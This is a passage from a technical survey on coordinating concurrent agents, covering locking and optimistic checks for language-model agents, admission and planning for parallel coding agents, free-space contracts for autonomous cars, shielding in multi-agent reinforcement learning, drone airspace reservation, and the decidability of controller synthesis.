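2. Every action goes through a registered tool that correctly declares what it reads and writes, and an agent deals with a notice before it acts again.
3. An agent that gets a notice judges correctly which parts of its work the change affects, and repairs exactly those.

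A program can enforce much of the second assumption, but the third depends on the model's judgement. In five of the 100 runs, an agent got the notice and wrongly decided that it did not matter. With so few runs, the true rate for such tasks could be from about 2% to 11%. The system also cannot detect these misjudgements, because an agent that correctly ignores an irrelevant notice behaves the same way.

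The guarantee applies only after all agents have finished and handled their notices. Until then, the live system can be in a state that no serial order could produce. If the release had begun during those 6.4 seconds, customers would have reached the bad image.

The second assumption rules out the ordinary command line, which declares nothing. The researchers therefore had a separate agent build registered tools on request. This agent was allowed to read the cluster but not change it. Agents with these tools completed 63 of 71 repair tasks, compared with 45 for agents with a command line. The researchers attribute the gain to the list of tools, which suggested what to check. Restricting agents to registered tools evidently did not hurt their performance, but the test did not involve conflicts between agents.

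### Conditions that a program can check

Some of these judgments do not need a model. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a refund of £80 when the limit is £100, and then waits for approval. In the meantime, the customer's display name may change, the limit may fall to £90 or £50, or another agent may pay the refund. An optimistic check would reject the refund in all four cases because each changes data that the agent read, but only the £50 limit and the other agent's payment make the refund wrong.

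The ATR system stores the conditions that justify an action, such as "the amount does not exceed the limit" and "nobody has paid this refund yet". Before the action takes effect, a program rechecks the conditions that a change could have affected. ATR gave the intended answer in all 210,000 test runs, but these repeated 15 cases, with rules written in advance and no language model. The tests show that the program works, but they don't show that anyone can write down all the conditions for a real task.

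In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off on a PostgreSQL database, using 16 operations such as restarting a job or withdrawing someone's access. When the intervening change was harmless, a check for a new version of the record blocked 80% of the actions, a check for any change in the system blocked all of them, and a check of the stated conditions blocked none. The conditions check also stopped every danger the conditions covered, but it missed all five dangers that the researchers added outside those conditions.

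The version check could fail when the model supplied the version number. Some models gave a different number from the one they had been shown, and the wrong number could match the record's new version by chance. An unsafe change went through in 4.9% of decisions, but in none when the surrounding program stored the number instead.

These checks also need a much shorter lock. The system has to block changes only for the milliseconds it takes to check the conditions and carry out the action, not while the model runs. In the budget test, coordinating access to only the budget was enough to let exactly 50 transfers through.

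### Why Khan's verdict on locking differs

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found locking affordable after comparing three runtimes: one without protection, one with locks and one with an optimistic check. Each ran three small workloads 100 times with GPT-4o and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *edit-review*, two agents work on the same document. In *plan-execute*, one agent writes a plan and another carries it out. In *triage*, three agents report, rank and resolve a problem. The table shows how often an agent wrote something based on data that another agent had changed since it was read, and how much locking added to the token bill.

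| Workload | Stale work, no protection | With locks | With optimistic check | Extra cost of locks, GPT-4o | Extra cost of locks, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit-review | 100% | 0% | 0% | Little or none | Little or none |
| Plan-execute | 0% | 0% | 0% | None | Little or none |
| Triage | 33% | 0% | 3% | 62% | 124% |

The rates of stale work are for GPT-4o. Locking cost at most about 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and 2.3 times as much with Claude. The optimistic check added so little cost that the difference could have been due to chance. It ran only when an agent wrote to the shared data, so it missed stale work in 3% of triage sessions, in which an agent read an old version of the ticket and passed on its decision in a message.

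Several design differences explain why locking did so much worse in *CoAgent*. Its agents read most of a cluster and kept their locks for the whole task. Khan's agents locked a few named items, such as "ticket" or "priority", before reading, and their whole sessions took seconds.

Khan's runtime also dropped an operation when it could not get the lock. This prevents deadlock but loses the agent's work. In edit-review, the reviewer's change failed to reach the document in every protected session. Locking dropped 285 operations in 700 scripted runs. *CoAgent* would have counted a run with a dropped operation as a failure, because it required both tasks to be complete. Khan used a program verifier to prove that the locking runtime never lets stale work through, but did not prove liveness.

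The two studies also measure different kinds of overhead. An agent uses no tokens while it waits for a lock, so token counts leave out most of the effect of locking. Where Khan reports time, the two studies' results are closer. Triage with Claude took 21.4 seconds with locks and 10.5 without. A separate timing study of 270 sessions found no clear slowdown, but in that study Khan's program triggered aborts at fixed rates and no agent had to wait for another.

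The studies reach different verdicts mainly because they compare locking with different things. Khan considers whether protection is affordable for a system that already runs several agents, and doubling a bill of about one cent per session may well be affordable. *CoAgent* examines whether running several agents at once is still faster than running them one after another, and a method that doubles the time two concurrent agents take removes the whole gain.

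On optimistic control, the studies largely agree. In a further test with up to 16 agents competing for the same data, Khan found that the extra token cost followed a straight line:

extra cost ≈ 108% × abort rate.

Each abort requires roughly one repeated generation. At the highest rate in the test, 0.93, the bill about doubled, close to the 1.83 times in *CoAgent*. The bill therefore depends mainly on how often agents conflict, which can rise steeply with the number of agents. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) ran PostgreSQL in its strictest mode, which aborts conflicting transactions. The database completed up to 1,120 transactions per second with 16 agent threads, but only 310 with 128.

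### How common the conflicts are

The MAST study of failures in multi-agent systems attributed 36.9% of them to misalignment between agents, which Yang and colleagues trace to stale readings and inconsistent data. Khan tested this explanation by running a stale-work detector on 600 runs from the MAST collection, and it found no cases. The detector could process only 48% of the collection, but the explanation looks wrong for the runs it covered. Few of those runs had agents reading and writing shared data in the way that stale work requires.

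Agents that do share data can easily lose updates. Khan asked four agents on Letta, a platform that lets agents share a block of memory, to add their next step to a common plan at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared.

A stale reading does not always matter, either. In cases where an agent had read an item before anyone had filled it in, Khan supplied the missing value and asked the agent again. A reviewer changed its verdict in all 43 cases, and an engineer changed its solution in 18 of 33. An editor writing a new text changed nothing important in 100 cases. This supports MTPO's premise that restarting an agent after every conflict wastes work, and shows that agents that assess others' work most need protection from stale readings.

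### Admission before writing

Another approach settles conflicts before the agents write anything. In *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026), each agent's task comes with a declaration of the parts of the code it will change. A program compares the declarations and lets two agents work at the same time only if their declarations do not overlap.

Nikolaev tested this on 30 pairs of programming tasks from *CooperBench*, half of which the benchmark labels as conflicting. One model wrote the declarations, and another did the coding three times for each pair and method. The *static* version reserved everything in the declaration from the start. The *dynamic* version initially reserved only the changes declared as certain. An agent could reserve the possible ones later, and the program blocked any change outside the declaration. A pair passed if both features worked in the combined code.

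| Method | All pairs passed | Conflicting pairs passed | Other pairs passed | Runs in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no admission | 23.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Static | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 96.7% |
| Dynamic | 22.2% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 40.0% |
| Always in sequence | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 100% |

Static admission more than doubled the share of pairs that passed, but it did so by making agents take turns in almost all runs, including 42 of the 45 in which they could have worked in parallel. Having agents always take turns worked equally well. Nikolaev estimates that this was also slightly faster (181 seconds against 188) and cost about a quarter as much, because it needed no declarations.

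Dynamic admission was much better at telling the pairs apart. It put 67% of the conflicting runs in sequence and only 13% of the others. But in 46 of the 90 runs, an agent needed to change something outside its declaration, and the program permanently stopped the agent. In 45 of those runs, the declaration included the right file but not the right lines. The program had no procedure for extending a declaration when an agent discovered more work.

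*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) lists as an open question how finely systems should track what agents read and write. Tracking whole files produces false conflicts that limit parallel work. Nikolaev's results show that tracking small regions risks missing real conflicts, because models cannot predict exactly which lines they will need.

The improvement from static admission is probably real, with a 95% interval of 10 to 60 percentage points. The interval is wide because the 30 pairs come from only seven programming tasks. The agents also got hints about where in the code to look, which agents in real use would lack. The model calls ran one at a time, so the study could only estimate how much time parallel work would save.

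Agents can also claim files as they work. In *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), a shared workspace refuses a claim on a file that another agent has claimed, but agents can still write to a file without claiming it. The workspace merges simultaneous edits character by character, so no text is lost, but two incompatible versions of a function can both survive. Cho and Lee had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build the software for a financial ledger and had a language model grade the results from 0 to 1. Two agents with claims averaged 0.67, agents sharing a workspace without claims averaged 0.58, and a single agent averaged 0.54. Two agents in separate workspaces, whose files a program combined afterwards, averaged 0.46, because one agent's file could silently replace the other's. Each kind of team had 14 runs or fewer, so it is unclear how much the claims themselves contributed. Quality fell when more than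 two agents took part.

### Planning the work in advance

Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, treats the problem as scheduling. The planner gets a list of tasks, each with the files it will change and the interfaces it relies on. It then works as follows:

1. If one task changes an interface that another relies on, the first must merge before the second.
2. If several tasks list the same file, the first one owns it, and the others must put their code elsewhere.
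3. The planner sorts the tasks so that every change to an interface comes before the work that depends on it.
4. It groups tasks without common files into batches that can run at the same time.

Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, compares the planner with no coordination and with a system that warns agents when it notices a teammate's change. The planner produced a working result in all nine scripted scenarios, compared with four for the warnings and one for no coordination. There were 13 merge conflicts without coordination, 12 with warnings and none with the planner. The warnings failed whenever agents worked at the same time, because each warning arrived after the edit.

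The perfect score follows from the design. Two agents cannot edit the same file at once if the lists are correct and every agent keeps to its own files, which the scripted agents always did. The experiments with real models are more informative. In one test with Claude Opus 4.8, none of five agents touched a file that the planner had assigned to someone else, but with only five agents, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 43%.

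In another test, one agent changed an invoice field from dollars to cents while a second agent wrote code that used it. With the planner, the combined code worked in all 15 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, all five with GPT-5-Codex and three of five with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It never worked with warnings or without coordination. But the planner also gave the second agent the exact change to the field, while the warning only mentioned that a teammate might be editing something. The test therefore does not show whether the schedule or the better information helped, and a detailed warning might have worked nearly as well.

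Muku wrote the lists of files and interfaces by hand. In Nikolaev's study a model wrote them, and the regions it left out stopped about half of the dynamic runs. NP-Bench therefore shows what a planner can achieve with correct lists, but not whether a model can write such lists for an unfamiliar task.

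## Robots, vehicles and the sharing of space

Vehicle collisions are irreversible, whereas developers can usually restore a file that an agent has overwritten. A coding agent can also pause as soon as it fails to get a lock, but a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and braking at 3.4 m/s² needs almost 15 metres to stop. And because a vehicle always occupies some space, it can never release everything it holds and start again. A rule for sharing roads must therefore reserve the space a vehicle needs to stop as well as the space it occupies.

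### Free space and two contracts

*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) describes a central program, the Runtime, that gives each vehicle a *free space*, an obstacle-free stretch of its planned route starting at its current position. In each cycle, every vehicle moves within its free space and reports its new position and speed, and the Runtime then issues new free spaces.

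Write v for a vehicle's speed, B(v) for its braking distance at that speed, f for the length of its free space and δ for the distance it travels in one cycle. A prime marks the values for the next cycle. The method rests on two contracts:

- **Vehicle.** If B(v) ≤ f at the start of a cycle, the vehicle chooses its speed so that δ + B(v′) ≤ f.
- **Runtime.** If the free spaces did not overlap and every vehicle stayed within its own, the Runtime issues new free spaces that do not overlap, each with f′ ≥ f − δ.

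Two free spaces that extend into the same junction count as overlapping. Under the condition f′ ≥ f − δ, the Runtime never takes back space that a vehicle has not yet used, because the vehicle may need it to brake. Safety therefore requires "no preemption", which is one of the four conditions for deadlock, so designers have to prevent deadlock in another way.

Together, the contracts preserve an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every cycle: each vehicle can stop within its free space, and no two free spaces overlap. The vehicle's contract gives B(v′) ≤ f − δ, and the Runtime's gives f − δ ≤ f′. Hence

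B(v′) ≤ f − δ ≤ f′,

so the vehicle can also stop within its new free space. The Runtime's contract guarantees directly that the new spaces do not overlap. Vehicles that stay in separate spaces cannot collide, however many there are.

### Two cars where two roads meet

Suppose cars 1 and 2 are approaching the point where their roads merge. Each is 30 m away and driving at 10 m/s, and each car's free space ends at the merge. Car 1 is on the priority road, so the Runtime extends car 1's free space past the merge but not car 2's.

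Bozga and Sifakis give an example of a controller that satisfies the vehicle's contract. Once a second, it chooses between accelerating at 2.5 m/s², keeping its speed and braking at 3.4 m/s², and takes the fastest option that the contract allows. The braking distance is B(v) = v²/(2 × 3.4). If car 1 continues at 10 m/s and both cars count as points, car 2 behaves as follows:

| Second | Position of car 1 | Speed of car 2 | Braking distance of car 2 | Free space of car 2 | Choice of car 2 |
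|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 m before the merge | 10.0 m/s | 14.7 m | 30.0 m | Keep speed |
| 1 | 20 m before | 10.0 m/s | 14.7 m | 20.0 m | Brake |
| 2 | 10 m before | 6.6 m/s | 6.4 m | 11.7 m | Brake |
| 3 | At the merge | 3.2 m/s | 1.5 m | 6.8 m | Keep speed |
| 4 | 10 m past | 3.2 m/s | 1.5 m | 13.6 m | Accelerate |

If car 2 kept its speed at second 1, it would travel another 10 m and then need 14.7 m to stop. It has only 20 m for the total of 24.7 m, so it brakes. At second 4, car 1 has left the merge, and the Runtime extends car 2's free space to car 1's current position. Car 2 would need 9.2 m to accelerate for a second and then stop, which fits within that space. It could therefore stop behind car 1 even if car 1 stopped dead at that moment.

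The Runtime admits one car at a time to a junction with a stop sign on every road. The car that has waited longest goes first, and a fixed ranking of the entrances breaks ties. Bozga and Sifakis write such traffic rules as logical formulas about speed and translate them into limits on free space. They prove that these limits satisfy the Runtime's contract for every rule except the one on traffic lights, which needs further assumptions about how the lights work.

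The invariant also holds if no vehicle moves. To ensure progress, Bozga and Sifakis add two requirements. A vehicle must move if it has a minimum amount of free space, about 2.2 m with the numbers above, and the Runtime must find that much space for at least one vehicle whenever all are standing still. Some vehicle is then always moving, although a particular one may still starve.

Traffic rules alone do not prevent deadlock. Cars can fill a roundabout so that none can leave, while others wait to enter. The Runtime therefore has to count the vehicles on every circuit of roads and junctions and keep the number below what would block it. Like the banker's algorithm, it refuses some requests for space that is still free. The published tests of the full system were small simulations with 5 and 18 vehicles.

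### Driving without a coordinator

Ordinary roads have no Runtime. In their later paper, Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, have each car work out its own free space from what it perceives and from the traffic rules. At a junction, the car first approaches cautiously, so that it can still stop before the conflict area. It may enter only when a clearance condition holds. For a car at a yield sign, the condition is

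V × t + B(V) ≤ d,

where V is the speed limit on the priority road, t is the time the car needs to clear the conflict area, and d is the distance from there to the next approaching car. In time t, the approaching car travels at most V × t, and it then still has room to stop.

Suppose car 2 is stopped at the yield sign and has to drive 20 m to clear the area. If it accelerates at 2.5 m/s², this takes 4 seconds. If the limit on the priority road is 50 km/h, an approaching car can cover 56 m in that time and needs another 28 m to stop, so car 2 needs a gap of 84 m.

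If car 2 can see only 80 m along the priority road, the method assumes that a car is approaching at the speed limit from the edge of that view. Car 2 would then wait forever, even if the road was empty. It would also wait forever if the traffic never left a gap of 84 m. The theorem in the 2024 paper covers collisions and compliance with traffic rules but not progress.

The two versions make different demands on a vehicle's controller, but both require an accurate braking distance and a controller that carries out the speed it has chosen. On ice, the true braking distance may be much longer than B(v), in which case the guarantee no longer holds. Under the Runtime, the controller needs little other information, because the Runtime has already accounted for the other vehicles. The Runtime also does not depend on how the controller chooses a speed. A learned policy could choose it, provided that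 a small, checkable program rejected any speed v′ for which δ + B(v′) > f.

Without the Runtime, the car itself must correctly perceive the road, the signals and the other cars. Bozga and Sifakis leave this to a separate module. Such modules use neural networks extensively, so the proof depends on a learned component that it does not cover. The proof also assumes that a car's view never shrinks from one cycle to the next and that other drivers obey the rules. If the approaching car in the example drives at 70 km/h instead of 50, it will be 6 m from the conflict area when car 2 leaves that area, but it needs 56 m to stop.

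### A central shield and regional shields

Robots that learn by trial and error are a danger even during training, because they have to try actions before they know the consequences. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, therefore placed shields between the learning agents and their environment. Their central shield checks the joint action of all agents. If that action could lead to a collision, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and the agents whose actions it changed get a penalty.

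They tested this on four grid maps with two agents each. An agent lost 1 point per move and 30 per collision and got 100 for reaching its target. Penalties alone did not make the agents safe. When the researchers raised the cost of a collision for a simple learning method, collisions still occurred, and on two maps the agents learned to avoid them by giving up on their targets. With a better learning method, the averages after 1,000 training episodes were as follows:

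| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, regional shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

The agents never collided with either kind of shield. The central shield raised the reward on three maps, possibly because it removed actions that disrupted learning. But the researchers could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents.

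They therefore divided each map into blocks of 3 by 3 cells and computed a separate shield for each block. An agent can cross a border only if one shield allows it to leave and the other allows it to join. If either shield blocks the move, the agent stays where it is, so the old shield keeps the agent's cell free until the move is certain. The delays at borders help to explain why agents sometimes earned less with regional shields than with the central one.

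Regional shields with blocks of 5 by 5 positions also worked in two tasks with four agents, and with them the agents never collided. In 20,000 training episodes without shields, the agents collided about 207 times in the task where their paths crossed and 14,419 times in the task where they had to reach opposite sides. Shielded agents got a similar reward in the first task but a lower one in the second, where unshielded agents got more by accepting collisions.

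These shields rely on a default action, staying put, that is always available to a robot on a grid but not to a moving car. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, also object that dividing the map helps only if few agents meet in the same region. Computing a shield for a crowded region is as hard as computing a central shield for a small map.

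### One shield per car

Brorholt and colleagues gave each agent its own shield and tested the approach on ten cars driving in a line. A program that acted at random drove the front car, and learned agents drove the other nine. Once a second, each agent chose to accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 2 m/s² or keep its speed. Its inputs were its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. That distance had to stay between 0 and 200 m.

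At first, a safe shield existed only for the last car in line. A car can keep its distance from the car in front, but it cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it, and after such a crash it can no longer control its distance. The solution was to let each car's shield assume that the car behind would not hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The last car needs no such assumption because no car is behind it, so the proof can start there and move forward one car at a time.

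Individual shields were far easier to compute than a central one. For three cars, two of them with agents, the researchers stopped computing the central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum distance to 50 m, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the individual shields took 3 seconds. For the full task, they computed one shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for all nine agents. The cars did not need to communicate while driving.

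The agents had to keep the gaps between cars small, and their score was the sum of those distances plus penalties for unsafe driving, so lower was better. The shielded agents scored 26,435, compared with 71,871 for shielded agents that moved at random. The best unshielded policy, which the researchers trained with a standard method called MAPPO, scored 16,854 by driving very close to the car in front and risking a crash. Most of the MAPPO policies did much worse, often scoring above 100,000, mainly because of the penalties.

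In a second test, ten agents controlled the tanks of a chemical plant. Three tanks got their supply only from outside providers, and the other seven could also draw on other tanks. The shielded agents did better than the best MAPPO policy, with a cost of 172 against 291. The researchers wrote the guarantees by hand in both tests, and they describe finding suitable ones as an art.

### Promises that depend on each other

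In the platoon, each car relies only on those behind it. Other tasks require agents to rely on each other. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example that could describe two robots at a narrow door. Each robot can go or wait, and the only unsafe combination is both going. If each robot's shield has to allow for anything the other robot may do, both robots must always wait. But if the second robot's shield makes it wait, the first robot's shield can let the first robot go.

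Adalat and colleagues call a set of such promises, one for each agent, a contract. They check the whole contract at once because each promise may be justified only if the others hold, so checking them one by one could be circular. Their procedure, much like the one for computing a supervisor, removes the states in which an agent has broken its promise. It keeps any other state only if each agent has a set of actions there such that every combination of actions from these sets leads to a remaining state. If the initial state remains and the promises together imply the overall safety rule, the contract is safe. Each agent's shield then permits only the actions in its set, so the promises hold regardless of the agent's policy.

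They tested the method on six tasks. In one, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises, the runner's shield has to allow for the others leaving their plates at any time, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. If the other two promise to stay until the runner has reached the goal, the runner can go through.

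In a warehouse task with two robots, an unloaded robot must not keep blocking one that is carrying a requested shelf. No independent shields exist for this rule, because whether the unloaded robot gets out of the way depends on what both robots do in the same step.

A program generated the candidate contracts and checked them before training. In the largest tasks, it considered up to 12,001 candidates and found up to 390 safe ones. During training, another program tried different safe contracts and favoured those under which the team earned the highest rewards. Where ordinary independent shields existed, contracts led to higher rewards than those shields did, closer to those of a shielded central controller. A stricter contract sometimes worked better than the one that permitted the most actions, since it can make it easier for agents to learn to work together.

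### Shields for robots that see little

A shield also needs enough information about the situation to determine whether an action is safe. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) studies robots that perceive only nearby cells and cannot communicate. Their shields can use memory to make up for this limited perception. In one example, two robots perceive nothing, but the designer has specified a safe sequence of positions for both. Each shield keeps track of the current step and permits only the move specified for that step.

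In further tests, robots moved at random on a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles, which left seven free cells. A strict shield kept the robots in safe positions without distinguishing between their possible observations, so it often made them stand still. A more permissive shield used every possible observation to allow as many safe moves as it could. A range of 1 in the table means a robot perceives the neighbouring cells.

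| Robots | Range | Shield | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the shield found no safe action | Runs in which all reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 1 | Strict | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 | Strict | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
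| 3 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Since the robots moved at random, the last column mainly reflects how much freedom the shield left them. The strict shield restricted them so much that they reached their targets less often than robots without a shield. The permissive shield worked well with two robots and a range of 1, but with three robots it failed to find a safe action in 41.4% of runs. Even standing still may be unsafe if another robot could move into the same cell. Having no safe action would be an emergency for a moving vehicle, so a low collision rate is weak evidence of safety unless one also knows how often the shield failed to find a safe action.

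When Yang and Yoshida trained two robots on a 3 by 3 grid, the permissive shield prevented all collisions and gave the best success rates. It worked about equally well whether they added it during training or afterwards.

### Reserving airspace for drones

Drone traffic management reserves space before a drone takes off. In the European Union, Commission Implementing Regulation 2021/664 sets the rules for U-space, the airspace that member states designate for drones using digital traffic services. Before each flight, the operator submits the planned route and times to a service provider. The provider authorises the flight if it does not intersect with another authorised flight in space and time.

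Special operations, such as police, rescue, firefighting and medical flights, have priority. Providers handle requests of equal priority in order of arrival, which is easy to check but gives operators a reason to book early. Providers must also keep checking authorised flights against new airspace restrictions and crewed traffic, and change or withdraw authorisations where necessary. The Runtime for cars may never withdraw space in this way. A drone that loses its authorisation before take-off can wait on the ground, but one already in the air still needs space to fly or land.

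Several providers may serve the same airspace, so two of them could authorise conflicting flights at the same moment. The technical standard ASTM F3548-21 prevents this with a form of optimistic concurrency control. Each reservation has a version number in a shared registry, and a provider that wants to add a flight must submit the current version number of every reservation the flight might affect. If any number is missing or out of date, the registry rejects the request and the provider has to fetch the latest plans and check again, which causes little disruption before take-off.

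The European regulation also provides for monitoring during the flight. Each authorisation states how far the drone may deviate from its plan. If a drone exceeds this limit, the monitoring service alerts the drone's operator, other operators nearby, other service providers and air traffic control. Member states decide whether to require this service. The service cannot steer the drone back into its reserved space, so safety then depends on how quickly the operators and the other aircraft react.

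## Limits of scale

A drone service provider only has to check a new flight against the flights it might affect, however many drones are in the air elsewhere. Other coordination methods are harder to divide into local checks. As the number of agents grows, a rule may take too long to compute or leave most of the agents waiting. It may also stop applying when agents join, leave or start sub-agents.

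### Computing one rule for all agents

A supervisor or central shield has to cover every combination of the agents' states. If each agent can be in ten states, seven agents have 10⁷ joint states and twenty agents have 10²⁰. A program that examines a million states per second needs ten seconds for seven agents and about three million years for twenty. TraceFix's search covered 7.7 million states with seven agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their maps.

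Some programs avoid listing the states one by one. The prototype by Bansal and colleagues, which constructs a central coordinator, represents sets of states with compact formulas but still scaled poorly. Constructing a coordinator is also much harder than checking a finished system of the same size, partly because the coordinator has to allow for steps it cannot observe.

### Local controllers for agents with locks

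One could instead give each agent its own controller, which bases its decisions only on what that agent has done so far. Gimbert and colleagues studied how hard it is to find such controllers for processes that take and release locks. A controller decides only some of its process's steps. In the dining philosophers problem, for example, it can decide which fork a philosopher takes first but not when the philosopher becomes hungry. The task is to find controllers under which the system never gets stuck.

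In general, this problem is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer for every system. Three processes and four locks are enough to make it so. Processes can use locks to pass information to each other, and this lets a very small system carry out arbitrarily complex computations. The problem becomes decidable under certain restrictions:

| Restriction | Meaning | Difficulty of finding controllers |
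|---|---|---|
| None | Processes may take and release locks in any order | Undecidable |
| Nested locks | A process may release only the lock it took most recently | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Two locks per process | The system may have any number of locks, but each process uses only two | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Two locks, locally live | In addition, a controller may not block a process that is running alone | In NP |
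| Two locks, locally live, exclusive | In addition, a process that asks for a lock does nothing else until it gets it | Polynomial |

Polynomial methods remain practical for fairly large systems. For a problem in NP, a program can check a proposed solution quickly but may have to try exponentially many. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because even checking a solution requires ruling out every sequence of events that would make it fail. NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial method, although the exponent here depends only on the number of locks.

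Limiting each process to two locks makes the problem easier because a few facts can then summarize a long history. For a stuck process, the only relevant facts are which locks it holds, which it is waiting for, and whether it has released one lock since taking the other. The controllers allow a deadlock exactly when one can choose these facts for each process so that every lock someone waits for has a holder, no lock has two holders, and the timings are compatible.

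The dining philosophers meet all the conditions in the last row. So do A and B, if they use only R and D and wait for each until it is free. An agent that needs a third file does not meet them all. A philosopher who puts down one fork when the other is taken breaks the exclusivity condition, and no polynomial method is known for that case. Giving way, which Havender recommended for deadlock, therefore makes controllers harder to compute. The drinking philosophers fall under nested locks.

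"Stuck" here means that no process can move, so the controllers still count as successful if A and B wait for each other forever while a third agent keeps working.

Checking existing programs is easier than finding controllers. For nested locks, *Model-checking lock-sharing systems against regular constraints* (2022) proves that it is NP-complete.

### Pnueli and Rosner's result

Pnueli and Rosner had found a similar limit in 1990, in a setting without locks. They asked whether a program could construct several processes from one description of what the whole system should do, if each process receives only part of the input. They proved the problem undecidable for two processes that receive different inputs and cannot communicate.

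*Parameterized Synthesis* (2014) retraces the proof that no general method can decide whether processes meeting a given description exist. The description used in the proof requires each of two processes, after a start signal, to print the successive states of a simple computer called a Turing machine, and it compares the two printouts. Neither process can tell how far the other has got, so each can pass every comparison only by printing the machine's true run. A method for deciding whether suitable processes exist would therefore also decide whether any given computation ever stops, which is impossible.

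Later work, as *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) explains, established that the decidable arrangements of processes are exactly those without an information fork, a pair of processes that each receive some outside input the other cannot read. Two coding agents with different users form such a fork. With incomplete information, requiring all the processes to be identical, as one might for copies of one language model, makes the problem undecidable even for some arrangements that were decidable without that requirement. A pipeline, in which only the first process gets outside input and each sends messages only to the next, is decidable, but the computation required grows extremely fast with its length.

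More communication helps only in some cases. *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (2012) found a decidable case in which processes are arranged as a tree, like a server with its clients, and share all their information whenever they synchronise. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studied two processes that send each other their complete histories in every round, over links that may lose one of the two messages. This problem is undecidable too. A sender may never learn whether its latest message arrived, and the uncertainty can grow without limit.

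They also gave a computer-checked proof that, for any restriction on message loss that a finite automaton can describe, the problem is decidable exactly when the processes can repeatedly reach agreement within a fixed number of rounds. For example, if process A's messages to process B always arrive, both can adopt A's proposal.

An undecidable problem can still have easy instances. A designer can impose a fixed order on locks and prove by hand that it works. The designer can also search only for controllers up to a certain size, but if the search finds none, a larger one might still exist.

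### Why the banker's algorithm is fast

The banker's algorithm runs in polynomial time because it uses little information about the agents. It assumes, among other things, that they hold all their resources until they finish. If they release some earlier, it refuses some requests that are safe.

Lawley and Reveliotis, in *Deadlock Avoidance for Sequential Resource Allocation Systems*, studied factories where each workpiece follows a known route and gives up one machine when it gets the next. Suppose workpiece 1 is on the lathe and must go to a shelf and then to the drill. Workpiece 2 requests the drill, and must then go to another shelf and then to the lathe. The banker's algorithm rejects the request because each workpiece would hold a machine that the other still needs. But the request is safe, because both workpieces can move to their shelves, freeing the lathe and the drill, and then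 move to the machines they need.

Allowing every safe request requires a harder search. The banker's algorithm never has to backtrack, but a factory workpiece takes up a new place when it moves and may block another workpiece, so the program may have to backtrack and try many orders. Lawley and Reveliotis prove that deciding whether a state is safe is NP-complete in such factories. *Avoiding Deadlocks via Weak Deadlock Sets* (2024) cites similar results for items moving through grids and other simple networks. Robots also give up one patch of floor as they take the next, and Müller concludes that the banker's algorithm does not apply to them directly.

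Safety is easier to check in some factories. A program can quickly detect a deadlock that has already formed, so if a layout has no unsafe states other than deadlocks, the controller only has to check whether the next move would create one. Lawley and Reveliotis also cite a 1977 result that the safety test is polynomial if processes request one resource at a time and use resources in a nested way. Without nesting, the test is NP-complete.

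### How many agents one lock can serve

Agents may spend most of their time waiting even under a rule that is trivial to compute. Suppose a job takes time T without any waiting, and the agent holds a certain lock for a share s of that time. Only one agent can hold the lock at once, so in a period t the agents can complete at most t/(sT) jobs. A single agent completes t/T. However many agents there are, their throughput therefore cannot exceed that of

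1/s agents.

If the share s is 0.4, twenty agents do the work of at most 2.5. Each job then takes at least eight times as long as it would without waiting, so the agents spend at least seven eighths of their time waiting. The twenty agents that Lin describes did the work of two or three, which would fit a value of s between a third and a half.

Once the lock is in constant use, adding agents does not raise the team's output, but holding the lock for less time does. In a ten-minute job, a share of 0.4 means that an agent holds the lock for four minutes. Twenty agents can all stay busy only if each holds it for at most 30 seconds. An agent can shorten its hold by preparing its change beforehand and taking the lock only to check and publish it. A faster model does not raise the team's output if it speeds up only the work outside the lock.

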